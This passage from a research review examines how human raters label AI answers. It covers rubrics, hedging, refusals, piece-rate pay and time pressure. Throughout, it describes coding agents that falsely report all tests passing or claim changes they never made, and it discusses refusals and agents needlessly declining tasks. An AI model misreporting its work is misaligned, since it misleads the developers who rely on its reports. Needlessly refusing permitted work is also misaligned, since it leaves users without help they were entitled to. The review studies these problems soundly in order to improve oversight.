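Without training, people correctly judged whether a person or a model wrote a passage 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Each evaluator read five passages of at least 100 words from stories, news articles or recipes. They guessed that a person was the author about two-thirds of the time, although half the passages came from the model. The researchers labeled the reasons evaluators gave in 150 responses. Of these labels, 47% concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Different evaluators also cited the same features, such as spelling errors or formality, as evidence for opposite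 conclusions.

A further 1,170 evaluators then received one of three kinds of training. Some read in longer instructions that repetition and factual accuracy could help them and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. Others practiced on three passages and saw the correct answer with an explanation after each. The rest did the same with pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by the model.

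All three kinds of training improved accuracy, but the best result was only 55%. Only practice on single passages produced a statistically significant gain, and that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The written warning did not help significantly, and Clark and colleagues note that it was also the easiest training to ignore because evaluators did not have to do anything with it.

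Examples changed what evaluators paid attention to. Their reasons focused more on content, and they considered a wider range of text to be possibly machine-written. This greater suspicion is a change of criterion, but it can't fully explain the higher accuracy. Half of the passages came from people, so suspicion alone would have led to as many new mistakes as new correct answers. Sensitivity also improved, but only slightly. An evaluator who is right 55% of the time and favors neither answer has a $d'$ of about 0.25, compared with zero for guessing.

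The task was also harder than most honesty judgments, because a short, fluent passage may contain no sign of who wrote it. Raters comparing the clean and candid reports can at least see that the two contradict each other. Still, warning raters about polish does not teach them how to recognize a false claim. The practice rounds with feedback came closer to doing so and cost the researchers $1.75 per evaluator instead of $1.25.

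### One overall choice or a list of criteria

Another way to make raters consider honesty is to turn the guideline into a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Raters must then score each answer's accuracy, and the answer with the highest total wins. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with direct choices in *JudgmentBench*, but they gave raters no honesty-first instruction.

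Fifty-one lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, such as analyzing a court order or drafting a checklist for a transaction. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the answers from prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The rubrics subtracted points for invented material.

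Direct choices matched the intended quality better than rubric scores did. Lawyers chose the higher-quality answer in 66.9% of the pairs, but it received the higher rubric score in only 54.2%, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a choice and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. The rubrics often failed to distinguish the answers, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

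However, much of the advantage of direct choices may come from length, since the higher-quality answers were usually longer. For 300 further comparisons, Yang, Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the lower-quality answer to reverse which answer was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers would have picked the intended answer about 55.7% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. This comparison is rough because rubric scores may also have benefited from length. They add that length may be part of quality in legal work, where a thorough answer has to cover unusual cases.

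Length also swayed the crowdworkers in Wu and Aji's study, so experience may not fully protect raters from its influence. Raters choosing quickly between two agent reports could favor the longer one in the same way.

*JudgmentBench* is weaker evidence about rubrics for honesty. Its prompts varied analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, nuance and willingness to take positions, but not honesty, and a lawyer who preferred an answer that admitted doubt might have gone against the intended order. Unlike a single choice, rubrics also leave a record of why an answer won. The researchers suggest that raters could use a rubric to prepare for a direct choice, much as some of Hosking and colleagues' raters listed errors before giving an overall score.

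A narrower alternative is to ask raters a single question. *MetaFaith* (2025), a study of how models express uncertainty, asked raters which of two versions of an assistant conveyed its uncertainty more helpfully and reliably. The instructions told them to ignore length and correctness. Raters saw three answers to the same question from each version and could treat contradictions among the three as a sign that the assistant was unsure. Raters without an answer key could use this to check whether a confident tone was justified. An honesty-first guideline would still have to consider correctness, because an assistant can give the same false answer three times.

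### A guideline read once or a question at every choice

These experiments changed the content of the instructions more often than how prominent they were when raters made their choices. If Ghafouri and colleagues are right that people often form preferences from whatever is in front of them, a question on the screen should influence raters' choices more than a page they read an hour earlier.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two approaches to instructing annotators. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators whether a response violated particular rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The two projects also used different models and raters, so comparing them doesn't show what effect the targeted questions had. *MetaFaith*'s instructions fall between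 these approaches and ask raters to keep the guideline open next to the answer form.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to measuring salience. In one experiment with 124 participants, they showed each path alongside its result on one of the two criteria, such as the number of points it had earned, but did not tell participants to use the numbers. Both kinds of display moved choices toward the displayed criterion (p < 0.01). The displays reminded participants of a criterion, but also gave them numbers that the control group would have had to work out.

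Another of their experiments changed only the question that participants answered. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" while other groups saw questions worded to encourage choices based on one criterion. These questions generally moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was significant only for some criteria in some versions of the game. Replacing "Which report is better?" with "Which report is more honest about the work?" might therefore lead raters to give honesty more weight, but a developer would need to test it.

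Laux and colleagues kept their instructions on screen for every photograph, so forgetting did not cause the difference between rules and standards. The results might differ if annotators saw the instructions only at the beginning, because full rules are longer than a standard and probably harder to remember.

An experiment needs four groups to separate the effect of wording from the effect of placement. Two groups would read a guideline once, one generic and the other honesty-first, and the other two would have the same guidelines on screen at every choice. The extra effect of placement may be small, so detecting it may take many judgments. If raters chose the candid answer 50% of the time after reading the honesty-first guideline once, and 55% of the time when it stayed on screen, each of those two groups would need about 1,560 independent judgments by the earlier formula.

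### When raters follow the instruction too eagerly

A prominent instruction may also lead raters who know that the developer wants honesty to reward phrases that sound honest, as InstructGPT's labelers may have done with hedges. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found a related habit in language-processing papers, where the phrase "rather than" became about seven times as common between 2019 and 2026. Writers often use the phrase to disavow a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism." This can be useful, but it can also make writers seem modest for disavowing a claim that nobody would have made.

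The researchers looked for the phrase in four public preference datasets. In the two rated by people, responses containing it had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length, so they would beat otherwise similar responses about 58% and 55% of the time. The responses may have differed in other ways that raters liked, and the paper does not report whether these raters had honesty instructions.

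Language models rated the other two datasets, partly on honesty. The odds ratios were 0.99 and 1.09, so these judges favored the phrase less than the human raters did. Differences between the datasets confound this comparison, but it gives no sign that asking a judge about honesty makes it favor disavowals.

Reward models also gave higher scores to sentences with a "rather than" clause. The researchers took 424 such sentences from research papers and scored each in three versions: the original, one without that clause, and one with an ordinary clause of about the same length in its place. All four reward models scored the original highest on average. The ordinary clause accounted for 54–70% of the gain over the shortened sentence, so most of the gain came from the extra words. The rest could come from the contrast or from the clause's particular content.

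The paper's only experiment with an honesty instruction uses the randomly assigned principles in UltraFeedback. These principles were given to the models writing answers, so the experiment doesn't test how the same instruction would affect raters. The odds that an answer contained "rather than" were 1.15 times as high under the honesty principle as under the helpfulness principle. If 10% of answers contained the phrase under the helpfulness principle, about 11.3% would under the honesty principle. The odds of using "not X but Y" rose by a factor of 1.34, while the odds of using "not only X but Y," which amplifies a claim, fell to 0.68 times their level under the helpfulness principle.

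A more specific principle, asking models to state their confidence, did not increase any of these forms. The models dated from 2023, and the effect on "rather than" was small, but the results fit the distinction between standards and rules. The general request for honesty increased phrases that sound careful, while the request to state confidence gave models something definite to do.

Raters might respond to a general honesty instruction in a similar way. Suppose the coding agent fixed the login bug and every test passed, but one version of its report adds that the agent did not do a full security review, which nobody had asked for. The sentence is true and sounds candid, but it tells the user little about the task. An experiment could add pairs like this to those with needless hedges and check whether raters choose the report with the empty disclaimer more often under the honesty-first guideline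 than under the generic one.

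## Answers that admit failure or decline to answer

A needless hedge does the user little harm, because the answer underneath may be just as good as one without the hedge. Raters find it harder to reward an admission of failure, because it shows that the work is incomplete or broken. To choose such an answer, they have to value its honesty above a loss of usefulness. That loss is sometimes only apparent, because the other agent left the same work undone and did not mention it.

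### Equal, better and worse work in the login example

The clean and candid reports discussed so far describe the same code. Raters may also compare two separate attempts at the task, where one agent did better work than the other.

When two answers contain the same work, an honesty-first guideline favors the one that reports its failures candidly. OpenAI's exception for much more helpful outputs shouldn't apply, since the user gets the same code either way. But guidelines rarely specify how much detail an admission needs. "Some tests may need attention" and a list of the two failing tests are both admissions, but the list is far more useful to the developer.

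If one agent leaves two tests failing and says so, while another leaves five failing and claims that all of them passed, the first agent's answer is both more honest and more useful. The rater doesn't have to decide which quality matters more, but can still prefer the wrong answer, because only the better one includes an admission of failure.

If the candid agent did the worse work, the right choice depends on whether the other agent reported its work accurately. An agent that left one test failing but claimed that every test passed did more useful work but described it falsely. Under OpenAI's exception, the rater would have to decide whether one more passing test makes an output "much more helpful" and whether a false claim about one test is only "slightly less truthful." Anthropic's line that lying isn't helpful gives no way to weigh the two. But if the other agent passed every test and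 reported that accurately, the rater should choose the better work, since both reports are honest. A guideline should state this. A rater who remembers only "reward honesty" might choose the report that admits failure, and training on such choices would favor agents that do less work and admit it.

A small model with invented weights shows how these cases differ. The candid agent always has two failing tests, and its rival always claims to have none. The log odds of a rater choosing the candid report rise by 0.8 if the rater sees that the rival report is false. They fall by 0.5 for each failing test the candid agent has above the rival's number, and rise by 0.5 for each one below it.

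| Rival's actual failing tests | Candid report chosen by a rater who knows the test results | Candid report chosen by a rater who believes both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Two (equal work) | 69% | 27% |
| Five (candid agent did better work) | 91% | 27% |
| One (candid agent did worse work) | 57% | 27% |
| None (rival's report is accurate) | 27% | 27% |

A rater who believes both reports always makes the same choice, because the clean report looks the same whether or not it is honest. Giving honesty more weight wouldn't help, since this rater sees no dishonesty to penalize.

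### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena users compare two answers and choose one or declare a tie. They have no honesty guideline, so their choices show how people judge admissions of failure by their own standards. Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt, in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*.

Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on most of them to sort the rest. In a technical refusal, the model declines because of its own limits, for example by apologizing that it has no real-time data when asked for the current gold price. In a technical disclaimer, the model states a limit but still tries to answer, for example by saying it can't be sure of a football team's next lineup but suggesting a likely one. In ethical refusals and disclaimers, the model cites safety, law or morality instead.

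| Kind of answer | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 33% | 31% | — |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

A technical disclaimer resembles a hedge: the model admits a limit but still tries to answer. In a technical refusal, the model says it can't answer and stops. After adjusting for the models involved, the length of the answers and their similarity to the prompt, Pasch found that disclaimers won about 10 percentage points less often than normal answers, and technical refusals about 21 points less often. Hosking and colleagues similarly found a heavy penalty for refusals in their quality scores.

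Ethical refusals did worst, with an adjusted loss of about 37 points, but they are weaker evidence of how people treat honesty because users may simply disagree with the policy the model is applying. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew these refusals as harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones.

An honesty-first instruction would have to offset a larger penalty for technical refusals than for hedged texts. Leaving out ties, technical refusals won about 26% of their comparisons, so an instruction would have to add about 1.05 to their log odds of winning to bring them to 50%. Hedged texts won about 45.5% of comparisons with plain ones, on the reading of Zhou and colleagues' figures that gives the larger penalty, so they would need only 0.18. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and some technical refusals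 were compared with other refusals.

Making refusals win as often as other answers would also be the wrong goal. A refusal should lose to a correct answer and beat an invented one, but Pasch did not measure whether the answers were correct. Refusals lost 46% of their comparisons, and in some of these users may have rightly preferred a correct answer. The classifier also disagreed with about 12% of the hand labels in a test set, so some normal answers were probably counted as refusals.

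Pasch found that longer technical refusals did not win significantly more often, although refusals closer in content to the prompt did slightly better. Partial answers may work better than longer apologies. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that giving general information without the details needed to act on it cut negative perceptions by over 50% compared with a flat refusal. It also found that six reward models undervalued these partial answers. The study covers safety refusals, where the model withholds something it could provide, so it is weaker evidence about models that don't know the answer.

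*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses data from the same platform, since renamed LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect users' choice of models. It concludes that stricter moderation by proprietary models lets lower-quality open-source models compete for risky prompts. So for some users and prompts, getting an answer can matter more than getting it from a better model.

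### Users were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals

In Chatbot Arena, users may choose a false answer because they believe it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured perceived accuracy and satisfaction separately in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people 18 TruthfulQA questions each, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were correct, some were deliberately false, and in four of the five groups some were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with every answer from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of all answers except refusals.

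Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. The reported averages and gaps imply scores of about 3.8, 3.0 and 1.4, respectively. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, so an inability to tell them apart doesn't fully explain their satisfaction with the false ones. Nahar and colleagues warn that RLHF based on such preferences could reward guessing.

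An honesty-first instruction could be used to get raters to rank refusals above false answers instead of below them, but participants didn't distrust the false answers very much. Accuracy ratings averaged 3.50 overall. Correct and false answers were equally common and their average ratings differed by about 0.82, so false answers averaged about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale. A rater who judged a false answer to be at least partly right could sincerely put accuracy first and still choose it over a refusal.

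The experiment also tested refusals under unfavorable conditions. The researchers avoided obscure topics, so participants could reasonably expect a capable model to answer the questions. A typical refusal was one sentence, with no partial answer or suggestion of where to look. Giving a reason, such as insufficient information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when participants saw two refusals in 18 answers. When they saw four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

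People were much more forgiving when they rated the assistant as a whole. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the groups that saw refusals and the group that saw none, although participants who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the refusing assistants lower. Preference labels record reactions to single answers, so labelers may penalize refusals more than users would after using the model for longer.

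In interviews reported in *Learning from AVA* (2026), one user of AVA, an AI assistant for policy and development research, called "I don't know" half of the answer, while another threatened to switch to Google if the assistant kept replying that way. Some users treated these replies as a cue to rephrase the question. A rater who sees one prompt and two finished answers can't rephrase the prompt, so may value the admission less.

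### Guidelines that rank admissions

Some projects gave raters explicit rules for answers that admit failure or decline to answer. Under the guideline in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open project that collected and ranked conversations with an assistant, raters should rank replies that admit not knowing below correct replies and above incorrect ones. Nahar and colleagues' participants had no such rule and were more satisfied with the incorrect answers than with the refusals.

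OpenAssistant's order settles the case the slogans leave open, where one answer is correct and the other admits ignorance. It also avoids teaching a model that admitting ignorance is always better. It is harder to apply to agent reports, because most unfinished work is neither entirely correct nor entirely incorrect. For example, an agent that repaired the login page but left two tests failing has done part of the job.

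Rules about skipping tasks may also keep admissions of failure out of the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a guideline with a flag for tasks that require capabilities the models may not have. For ordinary text tasks, raters flag and skip any comparison in which a response contains nontrivial code. If they also skip tasks beyond the models' capabilities, the labels will include few comparisons in which an honest model has to admit that it lacks a tool. Skipping these tasks saves money and avoids arbitrary rankings, but the reward model then learns little about how to score such admissions.

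Under the same guideline, raters must explain each ranking in 10 to 50 words. These explanations could show a developer whether a rater believed the false answer or recognized it as false and still wanted an answer. Neither guideline is evidence that raters followed the rules.

### Agent reports and admitted mistakes

No published study appears to have tested an honesty-first instruction on agent reports, or to have had people choose between a report that discloses a failure and one that hides it. The available studies provide only indirect evidence, and their participants had no honesty guideline.

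People who review code seem to penalize false reports. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) studied 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers can accept or reject. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of those whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, compared with 80.0% of the others. The most common mismatch was a claim that the agent had made a change it hadn't. However, agents that wrote false descriptions may also have written worse code, and reviewers could check the descriptions against the code. Accurate descriptions also don't necessarily admit failure, so the study can't show whether reviewers reward such admissions.

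Users of coding agents also react badly when they discover a false claim. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, 40.28% of user messages about a disputed claim expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Dealing with each problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The researchers selected these cases because users had objected, so some dissatisfaction was expected, but 30.71% of messages still expressed it after the first objections were excluded. A rater who only compares two reports doesn't experience these consequences, so the guideline may need to describe them.

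Reports often leave out what a rater would need to know. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested how many questions about the state of a task readers could answer from different records. Readers answered 92.7% of the questions with the full record and 52.0% with only the agent's reports. Showing the complete terminal output raised the figure to 73.6%, so a test log next to each report would probably help raters but not tell them everything. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions. An interface could therefore ask both agents the same questions, such as which checks they skipped, and show raters the replies.

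Studies of apologies are closer to preference labeling, because participants choose between two answers. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, had 162 people compare a chatbot's apologies for a false booking time, a biased career suggestion and an invented citation. Participants generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake to a bare "I'm sorry" or an expression of sympathy, but they favored sympathy after the biased suggestion and had no clear preference after the invented citation.

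In every pair, both chatbots admitted the mistake and corrected it in the same way, so raters chose only between wordings. The user in the story had also already noticed the error, whereas an agent that discloses two failing tests is telling the developer something new and hasn't fixed the failures. The study suggests that raters may prefer an admission that gives the cause, but it can't show whether they would prefer an admission to silence.

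### Which findings on hedges carry over

Zhou and colleagues found that people treat plain answers as certain, which probably applies to agent reports too. A developer who reads that the login bug is fixed may assume that the agent also checked the password-reset page. Hosking and colleagues found that people miss more errors in assertive answers. This should also apply to agent reports, since a report that mentions no problems is assertive and gives raters fewer clues about where to look.

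As with hedges, experiments need to test whether honesty-first instructions make raters favor admissions of failure in general, but with different pairs of responses. Besides true admissions, the pairs need to include reports that wrongly claim a failure, and honest reports of worse work next to accurate reports of better work. Raters who choose the admission in all of these are rewarding it regardless of the facts. This could do more damage than rewarding needless hedges, because a model that learns that admissions win could stop early, while one that overhedges may still do the work.

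Zhou and colleagues found a penalty of a few percentage points for hedges, while technical refusals in Chatbot Arena lost about 21 points after adjustment. Neither figure predicts how raters would treat a report on work that is mostly finished. The harm from too much caution may also differ between settings. Players of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game could look up the answer after a needless hedge, but an agent that needlessly declines a task leaves the developer to do it.

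Fein and colleagues' repair for reward models removed hedging from the model's representation of an answer. It is also unlikely to transfer directly, because an admission that two tests fail is information about the work, and a reward model that ignored it could not distinguish finished work from unfinished work. The repair might still suit pairs in which both agents did equal work, since the admission should not lower the score there. But in those pairs the rater also most needs to know what the other agent left out.

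## Time pressure and pay per item

Following an honesty-first instruction often means checking a claim, which takes time. Many projects pay raters a piece rate, a fixed amount per item, so raters who check more earn less per hour. The evidence on how this affects honesty judgments is indirect, because the studies of pay and time cited here measured accuracy, agreement or consistency on other tasks, not whether raters followed an honesty instruction.

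### What checking costs a rater

Suppose a developer pays $0.50 for each pair of agent reports. A rater who picks the better-sounding report after 100 seconds judges 36 pairs an hour and earns $18. A rater who compares each claim with the test log takes 300 seconds, judges 12 pairs an hour and earns $6.

| Share of pairs the rater checks | Average time per pair | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 seconds | $18.00 |
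| One in five | 140 seconds | $12.86 |
| Half | 200 seconds | $9.00 |
| All | 300 seconds | $6.00 |

The times are invented but realistic. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 crowdworkers judge pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on a screen that blurred all the text except where the mouse pointed. Raters who agreed with each other spent about 315 milliseconds per word. At that pace, reading two responses of average length takes about 86 seconds, so a 100-second judgment leaves about 14 seconds for anything else. Some participants complained that the blurring slowed them down, so ordinary reading may be somewhat faster.

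In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. At $0.50 a pair, the fastest would have earned $16.67 an hour and the slowest $4.31. Fast raters are not necessarily careless, and the researchers kept the labels of one very fast rater, a professional reader whose pace stayed steady and whose choices did not distort the overall result.

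A piece rate also affects how much each rater contributes to the dataset. Suppose half the raters judge by tone and half check everything, and in the same working hours the first group produces three-quarters of the labels. If the first group chooses the candid report 30% of the time and the checkers choose it 80% of the time, the average rate across raters is 55%. But only 42.5% of the labels favor the candid report, so training favors the clean one. Capping the number of pairs each rater may judge would bring the share of labels favoring candor closer to 55%.

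Raising the piece rate does not remove the incentive to skip checks. At $1.50 a pair, a rater who checks everything earns $18 an hour, while one who checks nothing earns $54. Skipping a check still saves 200 seconds, in which a rater who doesn't check can now earn $3 instead of $1.

Piece rates suit other kinds of work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) cites a study of an autoglass company whose workers performed significantly better after it switched from hourly wages to pay per unit installed. A badly fitted windshield is easy to notice, but a preference label looks the same whether the rater read the test log or guessed.

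### How projects set the price

Developers usually set the pay per item from an hourly wage and an estimate of how long the item takes. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) aimed to pay crowdworkers $10 an hour for labeling segments of scientific abstracts. It assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute, rounded the time up to whole minutes, and paid $0.05 plus $0.17 per minute, so most tasks paid $0.22 or $0.39. Under this formula, two agent reports totaling 500 words would pay $0.39, or $11.70 an hour for a rater who only reads them. A rater who spent another 200 seconds on the test log would earn $4.39 an hour. The formula may have suited the abstracts, but an honesty-first project that used it would pay nothing for checking.

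Timing real workers helps set fair pay only if those workers do the checking. Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* that the platform Prolific recommends wages based on the median completion time. Anyone slower than the median therefore earns less than the target wage. If most raters judge by tone, the median reflects how long tone judgments take, and the careful minority is underpaid. Lim and colleagues also cite a case in which a flat rate based on a pilot study cost 168% more than the real working times justified, and another in which it paid 16% less than the intended minimum wage.

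*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that the minimum hourly pay they would accept averaged $13.72, with a median of $12. At $0.50 a pair, those rates allow about 131 and 150 seconds per pair, which is enough to read both reports and glance at the log. One worker warned that extremely high pay also leads to rushing, because people try to finish as many items as possible before others take them. Assigning each rater a fixed set of pairs in advance would remove that reason to hurry. People who rate for large developers through contracting companies may work under quite different terms, so the survey is weak evidence about their pay or deadlines.

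Generous pay can reduce time pressure. In *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), researchers aimed for at least $25 an hour, partly so that annotators would feel less need to rush. They paid $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets that should take at most 15 minutes. An annotator who took twice as long would still earn $12.50 an hour, close to the survey's minimum. But one who finished in 10 minutes would earn $37.50 an hour, so working faster still raises hourly pay, even though fewer people need the extra money.

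### Why a bonus helped some annotators and not others

A developer could keep the piece rate and add a bonus for accurate labels. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested such a bonus in a randomized experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures, including deliberate errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

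Every worker earned £1.95. Half of the workers, chosen at random, could earn another £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer did not meaningfully change accuracy, which was about 67% across the experiment.

The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as a changed digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count to spot, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

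Agent reports can contain both kinds of error. A rater can compare a claim that 212 tests passed with a log that shows 210. To decide whether an agent "verified" a page that it only loaded, a rater needs a rule about what counts as verification, and may miss the error even with that rule.

The accuracy bonus in Laux and colleagues' experiment with photographs of building entrances helped only modestly. Ho and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling errors. Workers who could earn a bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those who could not (p = 0.042).

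| Experiment | Fixed pay | Bonus | Who could win it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, emissions figures | £1.95 | £0.75 | The most accurate 10% | No meaningful change |
| Laux and colleagues, photographs | £4.50 | £3.00 | Anyone with 8 of 10 sampled answers correct | Gain significant only with full rules |
| Ho and colleagues, proofreading | $0.50 | $1.00 | Anyone who found 75% of the errors that others found | 1.3 more errors found |

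The bonus in the emissions task was the smallest relative to fixed pay and the hardest to win. A worker with an average chance of reaching the top 10% had an expected bonus of £0.075, about 4% of the fixed pay. An annotator who labeled 78% of the photographs correctly, the average without a bonus, would have had about a 62% chance of getting at least eight of ten sampled answers right. That gives an expected bonus of £1.87, about 42% of the fixed pay. Ho and colleagues argue that a bonus has to be large enough for workers to notice. They cite an earlier experiment in which adding $0.03 to $0.30 had little effect, and another in which students did worse on test questions with a tiny bonus than with none.

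The type of task probably matters as much. Ho and colleagues compared four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on what they call effort-responsive tasks, where workers who spent more time did better work. The emissions task doesn't seem effort-responsive, because the correlation between a worker's time and accuracy was below 0.04. In the photograph experiment, extra time and the bonus were both associated with clearly better work only under the full rules. Both experiments suggest that a bonus helps when raters know how to turn extra effort into a better answer.

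Beck and colleagues offer similar explanations for their result. The task may have been too hard, the bonus too small or too remote, or the workers already trying their best. Some workers sent messages about their own motivation, and many spent longer on each screen than the researchers expected. Because the experiment varied only whether the bonus was available, it can't show which explanation is right. A larger bonus open to everyone might have helped with the changed digits, but it would probably have helped less with errors that workers didn't know how to recognize.

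Proofreaders who received an extra $1 whatever their results also found 1.3 more errors than those without it (p = 0.036). This does not necessarily contradict the argument that a higher piece rate increases the earnings workers lose by spending time on checking, because each worker could do the task only once and could not use time saved on one article to work on another. Fear of rejection may also have motivated the workers. Among those without a bonus, workers whom Ho and colleagues guaranteed the basic payment for finding a single error found 1.5 fewer errors than those without the guarantee. Raters who believe that nobody looks at their labels may likewise check less.

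For honesty judgments, how a developer decides who earns a bonus could matter more than the size of the bonus. Proofreaders can be compared with each other because a spelling error is an error whoever finds it. But if most raters prefer the clean report, a bonus for matching other raters would pay them to choose it, even if it is less honest.

### When flagging an error takes extra work

Beck and colleagues also tested adding a little work to the task itself, which is closer to the effect of a piece rate. Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Both groups saw the same tables and could accept a figure with one click.

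The workers who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more real errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the simple comparison (68% against 66%, p = 0.028) and no different after adjusting for the workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work mostly changed their criterion for marking a figure as wrong.

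This is better causal evidence than the comparisons of fast and slow workers, because the researchers assigned the extra work at random. It suggests that raters who must write a justification only when they call a report false will accept more false reports. Raters working under the HelpSteer3 guideline have to explain every ranking, so neither choice takes more work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether items are correct and another supply the corrections. For agent reports, one group, paid at its own rate, could check claims against the log, and another could then choose between the reports with those findings on screen.

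### Slower raters and assigned time limits

Some raters take longer because they are careful, others because they are confused, and hard items slow everyone down, so a correlation between time and accuracy mixes these effects. In the emissions task, the raw correlation was close to zero, but when Beck and colleagues sorted workers into four groups by time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes toward AI, slower workers were more accurate.

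They also marked more figures as wrong, including correct ones. Because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, a worker who became 10 percentage points more likely to reject any given figure would gain about 1.4 points of accuracy without getting better at telling right from wrong. Part of the benefit of extra time may therefore come from greater suspicion, which in an honesty task could lead workers to favor hedged answers in general.

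In de Langis and colleagues' study of reading behavior, three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses. Raters who disagreed with each other read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word versus 315) and went back and forth between the two responses more often. Pairs of similar quality probably slow raters down and make them disagree, so this result does not show that slow reading causes disagreement.

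Re-reading, in contrast, was more common among raters who agreed (p = 0.001). Raters returned to a section they had already left in 54% of trials, which De Langis and colleagues interpret as deliberate review. But raters went back to the response they eventually chose more often than to the one they rejected (38.4% of trials against 25.4%), so many seem to have been confirming a choice. A rater leaning toward the clean report could re-read it without returning to the sentence in the candid report that contradicts it.

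Raters also skipped more words toward the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. If an agent lists its finished work first and says only in the last line that it didn't check the password-reset page, raters are less likely to read that admission. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking questions about the later part of each response to encourage raters to read all of it. Asking what each report leaves unfinished would do the same, and would also remind raters of honesty just before they choose.

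High agreement also doesn't mean that the labels are accurate. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of ways to measure agreement, James (2026) warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, raters who all choose the more confident report will agree perfectly, even if that report is less accurate.

Measuring the effect of more time requires assigning time at random. Lim and colleagues had 30 crowdworkers name the breeds of dogs in 250 photographs, each shown for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, with ten workers assigned to each limit. The workers had first studied 500 other labeled photographs and passed a test, and they could take as long as they liked to answer after each new photograph disappeared. The limit mattered less as viewing time increased, and combining several workers' answers preserved the quality of the labels.

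Combining several raters' answers may not fix errors in honesty judgments, because it works best when people make different mistakes. If a short time limit pushes most raters toward the same assertive report, the majority vote will be wrong too.

James cites the same study as evidence that strict viewing limits reduce satisfaction, but Lim and colleagues report that workers preferred shorter limits. Neither claim has strong support, because each limit had only ten workers and the reported preference comes from a questionnaire about positive and negative feelings in general.

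Lim and colleagues cite research on reading, which is closer to the task of judging reports. Students in that research understood a text better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure. Moderate limits may keep raters focused, so removing every limit might not improve the labels. Wen and colleagues gave readers the same three-minute limit whichever model they judged, so we can't tell from the readers' errors how much the limit contributed.

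A time limit can also change the effect of a piece rate, depending on whether it sets a maximum or a minimum. A maximum of 100 seconds per pair leaves no time for checking. If raters instead had to keep each pair open for at least 300 seconds, someone who decided in 100 would earn no more than someone who used all 300, because neither could move on early. Some would wait without checking, but checking would no longer cost them money.

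An experiment could randomly assign raters to the generic or the honesty-first guideline and to a piece rate or an hourly wage. If the piece rate weakens the instruction's effect, that effect should be larger among raters with an hourly wage. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the instruction's effects under the two pay schemes would take about 785 independent judgments in each of the four groups when the shares are near 50%, by the formula used earlier for warranted and needless hedges.

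### Paying for measured care

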